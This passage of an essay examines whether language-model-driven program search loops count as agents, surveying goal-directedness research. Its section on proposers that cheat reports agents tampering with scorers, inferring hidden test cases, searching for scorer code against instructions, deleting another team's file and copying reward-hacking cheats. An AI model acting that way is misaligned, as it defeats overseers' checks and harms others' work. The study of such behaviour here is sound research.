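A poor proposal from a model asked only to improve a program doesn't show that the model lacks a goal. An experimenter could ask the model separately to find a weakness in the parent, predict which of two edits will score higher, and write a specified edit. If it does all three well but still returns a careless program in the search, the problem isn't a lack of ability, but it might be another goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only directedness toward the goal in the prompt, and they note that training for short or quick answers could work against careful measurement.

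A model's low effort may also matter less in a search loop. On three of the four main tasks, the models needed prompting before they reliably recognized that their first idea might not be the best. A search loop requests another program regardless, so the search can continue even if the model would have stopped on its own.

### A pull toward useless keys

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behavior and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model chose a best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying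 on a simple habit such as going right.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games.

Like the toy proposer that tends to add ones, a model asked to improve a program might add things that usually accompany good code, such as a popular technique, whether or not they raise the score. Bhan and colleagues may have seen an example in their search for programs that fill a grid with as many ones as possible without creating a forbidden pattern. Some of the evolved programs relied so heavily on random search that the researchers explicitly discouraged it. But those programs may also have scored well, so the model's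 tendencies may not be the cause.

Arghal and colleagues looked for a goal inside the model by training probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. Of the model's mistaken moves, 58% would have been best moves if the reconstructed maze had been the real one. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

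The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. An inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good by chance, and the model's moves fit the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83%). Directly altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once. They could reconstruct a map from the model, but they didn't establish that the model uses it to choose its moves.

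The goal square in the maze is visible, but a proposer isn't shown where a better program lies, so it would need some internal estimate of which changes will raise the score. Researchers could look for this estimate by training a probe to predict a new program's score before the scorer runs it. A successful probe would show that the model has information about program quality, but that information might not affect what the model writes.

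### What carries a goal from one call to the next

Tests of a single task can't show whether a proposer pursues a goal over a whole search. That depends on what it keeps between calls, and proposers in newer designs keep much more than FunSearch's does.

| Proposer | What can carry a goal forward | Verdict on the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, one call per program | The instructions and the database, which the loop supplies again each time | May pursue a goal within a call, but the loop provides the continuity |
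| Persistent agent | Its conversation and its own written summaries | Can pursue a plan through the whole run |
| Model trained during the search | Its changed weights | An agent together with its training; by itself, perhaps only a creature of habit |

A frozen model's weights carry over too, but they were fixed before anyone chose the problem. Bhan and colleagues' search shows that the loop's direction depends little on any one model. They picked a model at random for each new program, at first between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model handled only some of the calls, yet the search kept looking for fuller grids and settled three previously open cases. The cheaper models could design a basic program, but the last improvements needed a stronger model.

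### An agent that runs its own experiments

In AgenticEvolve, the model on each island keeps its conversation going throughout the search. Peng and colleagues tell it that it is "the engine of an evolutionary program search" and let it decide what to investigate. It can write and run up to ten test scripts before submitting a program to the scorer. If the conversation gets too long, the model writes a summary for its successor, covering what failed, what it has established, its current hypothesis and its next step. Its plans can therefore carry over into a new conversation.

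One task was to pack items into bins as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. In one run, the model generated 400 practice sequences before submitting anything. It found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps too small for any item. It then estimated how much of each possible gap would end up wasted, wrote a rule to reduce that waste, and tuned the rule on its practice sequences. On the hidden test cases, its first submission cut the excess over a theoretical minimum from 6.6% to 5.4%.

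Peng and colleagues measured what the experiments contribute by comparing AgenticEvolve with a version that keeps the conversation but can't run test scripts. They also ran OpenEvolve, which calls the model once per program. The results are averages over five runs, and lower is better. The scheduling figures are delays relative to a published rule.

| Task and model | AgenticEvolve | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
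|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Bin packing, GLM | 4.5% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Job scheduling, DeepSeek | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Job scheduling, GLM | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Job scheduling, Qwen | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A lasting conversation would let a model retain a plan, but without experiments it never produced results significantly different from OpenEvolve's. Five runs are too few to rule out a small effect. Adding experiments did improve the results, but it made the search several times as expensive, and Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the version without them would do as well on the same budget.

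The model also behaved differently when it could experiment. On twelve problems that involved recovering an equation from data, AgenticEvolve submitted 316 programs and recovered eleven equations, some with negligible extra terms. The version without experiments submitted 3,988 and recovered six. On 33 of AgenticEvolve's 36 islands, the search ended because the model stopped using its tools, long before it reached the limit on submissions. A standard proposer cannot stop the search. An observer who assumed the model wanted to find the equation would expect it to stop once it seemed to have succeeded.

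This proposer has a much stronger claim to be an agent than a model that answers one prompt at a time. It chooses what to investigate with a limited number of tests and revises its plans based on the results. It also takes over part of the selection rule's work by deciding which stored program to build on. In Demski's terms, it is a controller that runs its own small searches.

### A proposer that learns the problem

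*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which changes the proposer's weights during the search. It trains the open model gpt-oss-120b on a single problem for 50 rounds, at a cost of about $500 per run. In each round the model writes 512 programs, and training makes programs like the best ones more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the average reward. A search needs only one excellent program, so TTT-Discover instead raises

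J = ln E[exp(β·R)],

where *R* is a program's reward, E is the average over the programs the model writes from a given starting solution, and β sets how much extra weight the best ones get. Suppose a cautious model always earns 3, while a bold one earns 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The cautious model has the higher average, 3 against 1. But with β = 1, its *J* is 3 and the bold model's is ln(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9), or about 7.7. Training would therefore favor boldness. In effect, the designers have built into the training a preference between safe edits and risky rewrites.

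The proposer does get better at the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it wrote faster programs for graphics processors as training went on. The best took 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The system also lowered the best known bound on Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets of numbers from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

The tendency toward high scores is now partly in the model's weights. As with EvoTune, the proposer and its training together count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the trained model may have learned only a habit. If the scorer started counting zeros instead of ones, a toy proposer trained to add ones might keep adding them until further training changed it.

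Training may also teach the model to pursue something that merely accompanies a high score, a problem Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with red doors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the model as a means to one good solution, so any goal or habit it picked up would outlast the run only if someone reused the weights.

### Proposers that cheat

Although the scorer determines which programs survive, a proposer's dispositions can affect where the loop ends up as well as how fast it improves. Suppose a flaw in the toy loop's scorer gives 0000 a score of 5. Starting from 0011, the blind proposer never reaches 0000, because it would have to pass through programs that score 1, so the loop still ends at 1111. If the proposer instead writes 0000 outright once in every hundred proposals, the loop ends at 0000, after a hundred proposals on average, even though the scorer and the selection rule are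 the same.

Models differ widely in how readily they take such shortcuts. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

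Those agents were using tools to do everyday jobs, so applying their rates to a proposer is speculative. If the rates carried over and proposals were independent, a proposer with a rate of 0.8% would write its first cheat after 125 proposals on average. At 62.8%, it would need one or two proposals. The selection rule would favor a cheat that scored higher, so even the best model's rate would be too high for a long search. A real rate would depend on how easy the flaw is to notice. Only two of Oved and colleagues' forty AdaEvolve runs, each with 200 proposals, ended with the one-transaction trick.

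A model may take the shortcut even when it is forbidden. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own evaluations without prompting any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

Peng and colleagues found similar behavior in an actual program search. Three of AgenticEvolve's test scripts were attempts to infer the hidden test cases from the scores. After an error message showed the scorer's location, another model searched the computer for the scorer's source code and tried to load it, despite instructions to stay in its own directory. All these attempts failed. A frozen proposer has fewer opportunities for this because it can act only through the programs it writes.

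### Copying cheats that worked

A search loop shows its proposer the programs that have done well, so one successful cheat can become an example for later calls. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents respond to such examples. The agents, all language models with fixed weights, solved programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' programs, labeled accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% among agents who saw an accepted cheat in it.

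Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and also learn a working method from it. Learning the method would explain why so many agents copied a rejected cheat.

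Nobody has run this experiment on a program database, but the setting is very similar, since a high score is much like an "accepted" label. However, the proposer's task is to modify a parent program, so even a proposer with no inclination to cheat will often leave the parent's cheat in place. Many task descriptions also don't define cheating, whereas Vaid's agents were breaking an explicit rule. Copying cheats in a search loop would therefore be weaker evidence about the model's dispositions, although it would do the same damage to the search.

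The choice of model still matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It does sometimes cheat, however, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives its rate in Gray Swan's tests as 4.1%. Even an honest proposer can't remove a cheat that is already winning. Someone has to correct the scorer and rescore the program, as with any mistaken score.

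Whether cheating carries over to a new problem depends on what the proposer keeps from the earlier one. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among those continuing the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. A persistent proposer might carry the habit over through its conversation, but much less through written notes. A frozen proposer that starts again with an empty database would carry over nothing from the earlier search. Training could make the habit last longer. InternetUA describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

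An early run of AgenticEvolve's version without experiments shows how the benefits of a cheat can spread. On one island, a program located data that the model wasn't supposed to see, and later programs sent back calculations from that data in error messages, revealing a number the model needed for the equation it was trying to recover. The number reached the other two islands when they exchanged programs, so the models there could use it without breaking any rule themselves. Peng and colleagues then restricted the error messages and repeated the runs.

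## Is there a fact about which part is the agent?

Some of the verdicts so far depend on what the observer chooses to model. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the toy loop with the blind proposer contains an agent if the observer models a whole run as one choice, but not if the observer models every proposal and selection separately. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure any system's agency without first choosing a reference frame.

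"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" (Abel et al., 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal and divides it into four properties, drawing mainly on Barandiaran et al. (2009) and Moreno (2018). An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A reference frame determines how to judge these properties by specifying where the boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behavior count as adapting.

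| Property | Proposer | Search loop | Loop with its designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Around the language model | Around the model, scorer, selection rule and database | Around all of these and the people |
| Source of action | Writes only when the loop calls it | Runs by itself once someone starts it | Decides when to start and stop |
| Goal | What the task description asks for, or a habit from training | A higher number from the scorer | A theorem or faster code |
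| Adaptation | Its output changes with the prompt | Its database changes with the scorer | People rewrite a faulty scorer |

### Moving the boundary

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary problem with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A closer example, from Jiang (2019), is a learning algorithm that uses a neural network. The boundary could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and the best policy can change with that choice. Language models raise the same issue because the network computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and a random draw then picks one. The proposer responds identically to the same prompt if the draw is outside the boundary, but may write a different program each time if the draw is inside. This choice also affects the blind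 proposer, which is almost entirely a random draw.

But choosing a boundary also chooses which system we are asking about. A tree's height isn't relative just because we could have measured a different tree. Abel and colleagues recognize that the boundary may seem like a special case, so they don't rest their argument on it alone.

For the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. For less obvious cases, they use Kenton and colleagues' method, whose answer depends on which variables the causal model includes. In a search loop, an observer who records only when new programs appear will trace them to the code that calls the proposer, while one who records what the programs contain will trace much of that content to the language model's weights.

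An observer can find a goal to fit any behavior, as with Dennett's lectern. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome, for example, fits any system because every behavior scores the same. The observer therefore needs a principle for ruling goals out. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) uses a strict one, requiring an agent to determine its own goals. A standard loop fails this requirement because the user writes the scorer. AlphaEvolve's model can write instructions for its own later prompts, but it can't change what the scorer measures. The loop clearly meets the requirement only if its designers are counted as part of it.

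Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A frozen proposer adapts if any change in output counts, but not if its rule for turning prompts into programs has to change. The same distinction applies to the loop, whose database changes while its rule for updating the database stays fixed, and even to TTT-Discover, which trains its proposer with a fixed procedure.

These examples show that observers who make different choices can reach different verdicts, but not that the choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues call them. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and give no formal proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention that one might prefer frames that predict or explain well.

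### A higher score, or a higher score on these test cases

Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concentrates on the goal. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to any goal makes a new goal, and the same behavior will often fit both. In a search loop, the goal could be "a higher score" in general or "a higher score on these test cases". Nobody can distinguish the two without running the programs on other test cases.

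Behavior can sometimes distinguish a narrow goal from a broad one. Suppose the toy programs have a fifth bit that the scorer ignores, and the parent is 00110. The narrow goal is more ones among the four bits that the scorer tests, and the broad goal is more ones among all five. A proposer always flips one of the two zeros among the tested bits, choosing evenly. Its MEG is ln 5 − ln 2, or 0.92 nats, toward the narrow goal, but only ln 5 − ln 3, or 0.51 nats, toward the broad one. The broad goal fits less well because a proposer pursuing it would be expected to flip the fifth bit a third of the time. Over ten such choices, the behavior is about 58 times as probable under the narrow goal as under the broad one. This test works only because the proposer could have flipped the fifth bit, which would serve the broad goal but not the narrow one. An observer could always add another condition to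 a goal, such as "on this computer", that no choice so far has tested.

The best description of the goal also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. The narrow goal fits the selection rule, which receives only the numerical score. The proposer may read a description that asks for a general method, and the designers usually want such a method, as Georgiev and colleagues did in their tiling search.

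Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the result depends on the formal model. The diagrams behind MEG assume a single agent in an environment with no other decision-makers. If two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The modeler has to decide in advance whether they are cooperating or competing, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. AgenticEvolve could pose this problem because it has several persistent models.

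Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognize it. But they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been at fault, and Arghal and colleagues had more success using a network's activity instead of its weights.

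They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They want researchers to keep making such measurements, but to state their assumptions and use the methods only where those assumptions are reasonable. This is milder than their title suggests. Once someone has specified the model, how well it fits a particular loop is a matter of fact.

### Treating a system as if it were an agent

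Another group of researchers accepts that one system can have many interpretations. In their "as if" program, they study what it means to treat something as if it were an agent, and leave aside whether it really is one. Under this approach, thermostats are worth studying even if they aren't true agents.

In the version by McGregor and colleagues, the observer attributes a goal to the system together with beliefs about the world, which needn't be accurate. Suppose the scorer counts zeros and the toy proposer always adds a one. We could say that the proposer wants ones, that it wants a low score, or that it wants a high score but mistakenly believes that the scorer counts ones. Its behavior is optimal under all three interpretations. Another interpretation is always available, in which the system believes that doing anything else would permanently end its chance of reaching its goal. McGregor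 and colleagues doubt that this one would ever explain much, but their framework can't yet rank interpretations. They suspect that a ranking might come from considering the limits on a system's memory and computing power.

The beliefs an observer attributes to a proposer can depend on the proposer's goal. Suppose a proposer needs to find a record program only once and can't tell whether an earlier call already found one. There is a 90% chance that it did, in which case a small edit would produce another record. Otherwise, only a complete rewrite would work. The proposer should choose the rewrite, because the edit would work only if a record had already been found, and a second record would add nothing. It will then behave as if it were certain that no earlier call had succeeded. If its goal were to produce as many records as possible, it should choose the edit.

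*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) questions whether behavior can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. Orseau and colleagues' test assumes that the observer already has well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. But McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic behavior is optimal for some goal and environment, so no such behavior is unique to agents. The test's result therefore depends on its list of goals.

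In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) study systems that keep something within acceptable limits. An observer chooses a "good set" of states. A controller is a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, the controller and its environment stay in the good set forever. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial.

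In the toy loop, suppose the good set is the programs that score at least 3. Once the loop reaches one, its score never falls below 3, whatever the proposer does. The selection rule is therefore a good regulator, with the proposer as its environment. But apart from technical details, the definition is symmetric, so an observer could instead call the proposer the regulator and the selection rule its environment, and even the blind proposer would then qualify. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer might attribute different ones.

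They also say that the choice is "not arbitrary", because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets conditions that rule out some interpretations. It defines an agent as a system together with a consistent interpretation of it. For an interpretation to be consistent, each internal state must correspond to a belief, the belief must change with each input as Bayes' rule requires, and the system must take the best action given its belief and goal.

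Suppose the toy loop tries 0001 from the parent 0011 and rejects it. The loop keeps no record of the attempt, so its state doesn't change, and any belief we attribute to it must stay the same too. We therefore can't consistently say that the loop was unsure how 0001 would score and has now found out. That interpretation could fit a loop that stores every child, as in AlphaEvolve's pseudocode, but not a frozen proposer on its own.

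### What experiments can settle

Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on which variables the model includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler leaves out only the blueprint, and the utility if the modeler leaves out only the readings.

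A search loop gives the same pattern when the designers choose a scorer in order to get a useful program:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer, final program, usefulness | Scorer | Usefulness |
| Final program, usefulness | Final program | Usefulness |
| Scorer, final program | Scorer | Final program |

If the designers need zeros instead of ones, they will choose a different scorer. The loop will still turn scorers into programs the same way, so in the full model only the designers adapt. A model without the scorer shows only that the final program changes with the designers' needs. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction between such models. In their thermometer example, the mechanism behind the thermometer is how it depends on the blueprint in one model and which thermometers people build overall in the other, and only the second changes when the requirements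 change.

Once the modeler has chosen the variables, experiments determine the labels. Kenton and colleagues also limit the choice of variables. It must be clear how to measure and change each one, and no value of one variable may logically exclude a value of another. A model can't include both the final program and the number of ones in it, since 1111 can't contain zero ones. It can include both the final program and the number that the scorer returns, because replacing the scorer could change that number without changing the program.

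Experiments don't settle one remaining choice, which is whether to include mechanism variables in the model. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a modeler can describe the same mouse and cheese with or without them, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. MEG has the same value in both versions.

But MEG depends on the choice of target, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating it as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. A low value may mean only that the observer chose the wrong target. For example, a toy proposer might always make the first and last bits match. From 0011, it flips the first or last bit with equal probability, so it raises the score as often as it lowers it. Its MEG is objectively zero toward the score and 0.69 toward matching ends, which is as high as the perfect proposer's MEG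 toward the score.

### Does a frame make the question empty?

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. They propose a test that sorts systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they do. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

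This test also needs a frame. A standard search loop follows fixed rules and belongs to Class II if we treat the database as memory. But if we treat the database as part of the rule that turns a parent into a child, the loop changes that rule as it runs and belongs to Class III. Kagan and colleagues also assign a system to the highest class of anything it contains, so even the simplest loop belongs to Class III if we draw the system's boundary to include the designers.

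*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* raises the worry of an infinite regress. If an outside agent has to draw a system's boundary, another agent must draw that agent's boundary, and so on. But a frame doesn't require an observer. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the ground, whether or not anyone measures it. The question of how fast the passenger is moving is meaningful, but it needs a frame to have an answer. So does the question of whether a search loop is an agent, although physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has worked out such rules for agency.

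*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) concludes that claims about agents are comparable only when they rest on the same choices, including how far ahead to look. Suppose we run toy loops with the blind proposer under two scorers, one that counts ones and one that counts zeros. After one proposal, half the runs under each scorer are still at 0011, so the change of scorer has made no difference to them. After seven proposals, fewer than 1% are still there. Someone who compared one loop after a single proposal with another after seven might wrongly conclude that the second was better at adapting.

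The analogy with speed fails in one respect, because some descriptions of a loop predict its behavior better than others, while no reference frame gives the correct speed. The next table compares four ways to predict which program the toy loop will hold after one step from 0011. Each figure is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a description gives to the actual outcomes. Where a description includes an agent, the observer fits the agent's reliability to the behavior, as in MEG.

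| Description | Blind proposer | Informed proposer | Perfect proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five outcomes are equally likely | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The loop is one agent that wants ones | 24% | 32% | 50% |
| The proposer picks at random, and the rule keeps the higher scorer | 35% | 29% | 25% |
| The proposer wants ones, and the rule keeps the higher scorer | 35% | 35% | 50% |

With the blind proposer, treating the loop as one agent predicts much less than describing its two parts, and adding a goal for the proposer doesn't help. With the informed proposer, attributing a goal to it raises the figure from 29% to 35%. With the perfect proposer, treating the whole loop as one agent works as well as any other description. The observer can choose any of these descriptions, but how well each one predicts depends on the loop.

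The best frame also depends on what we want to predict. If we treat the loop as one agent, we correctly predict that long runs will end at 1111 with any of these three proposers, even if we don't know which one is running. The prediction fails if the proposer can only add zeros. We have to include the designers as well as the loop to predict that a search will soon get a new scorer if it crashes the servers, as happened in Kramár and colleagues' search for prompts.

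Nobody has published a comparison like this for a real search loop. Predicting whole programs would be impractical, but an observer could use each description to predict something simpler, such as whether the next program will outscore its parent, and test those predictions on runs the description was not fitted to.
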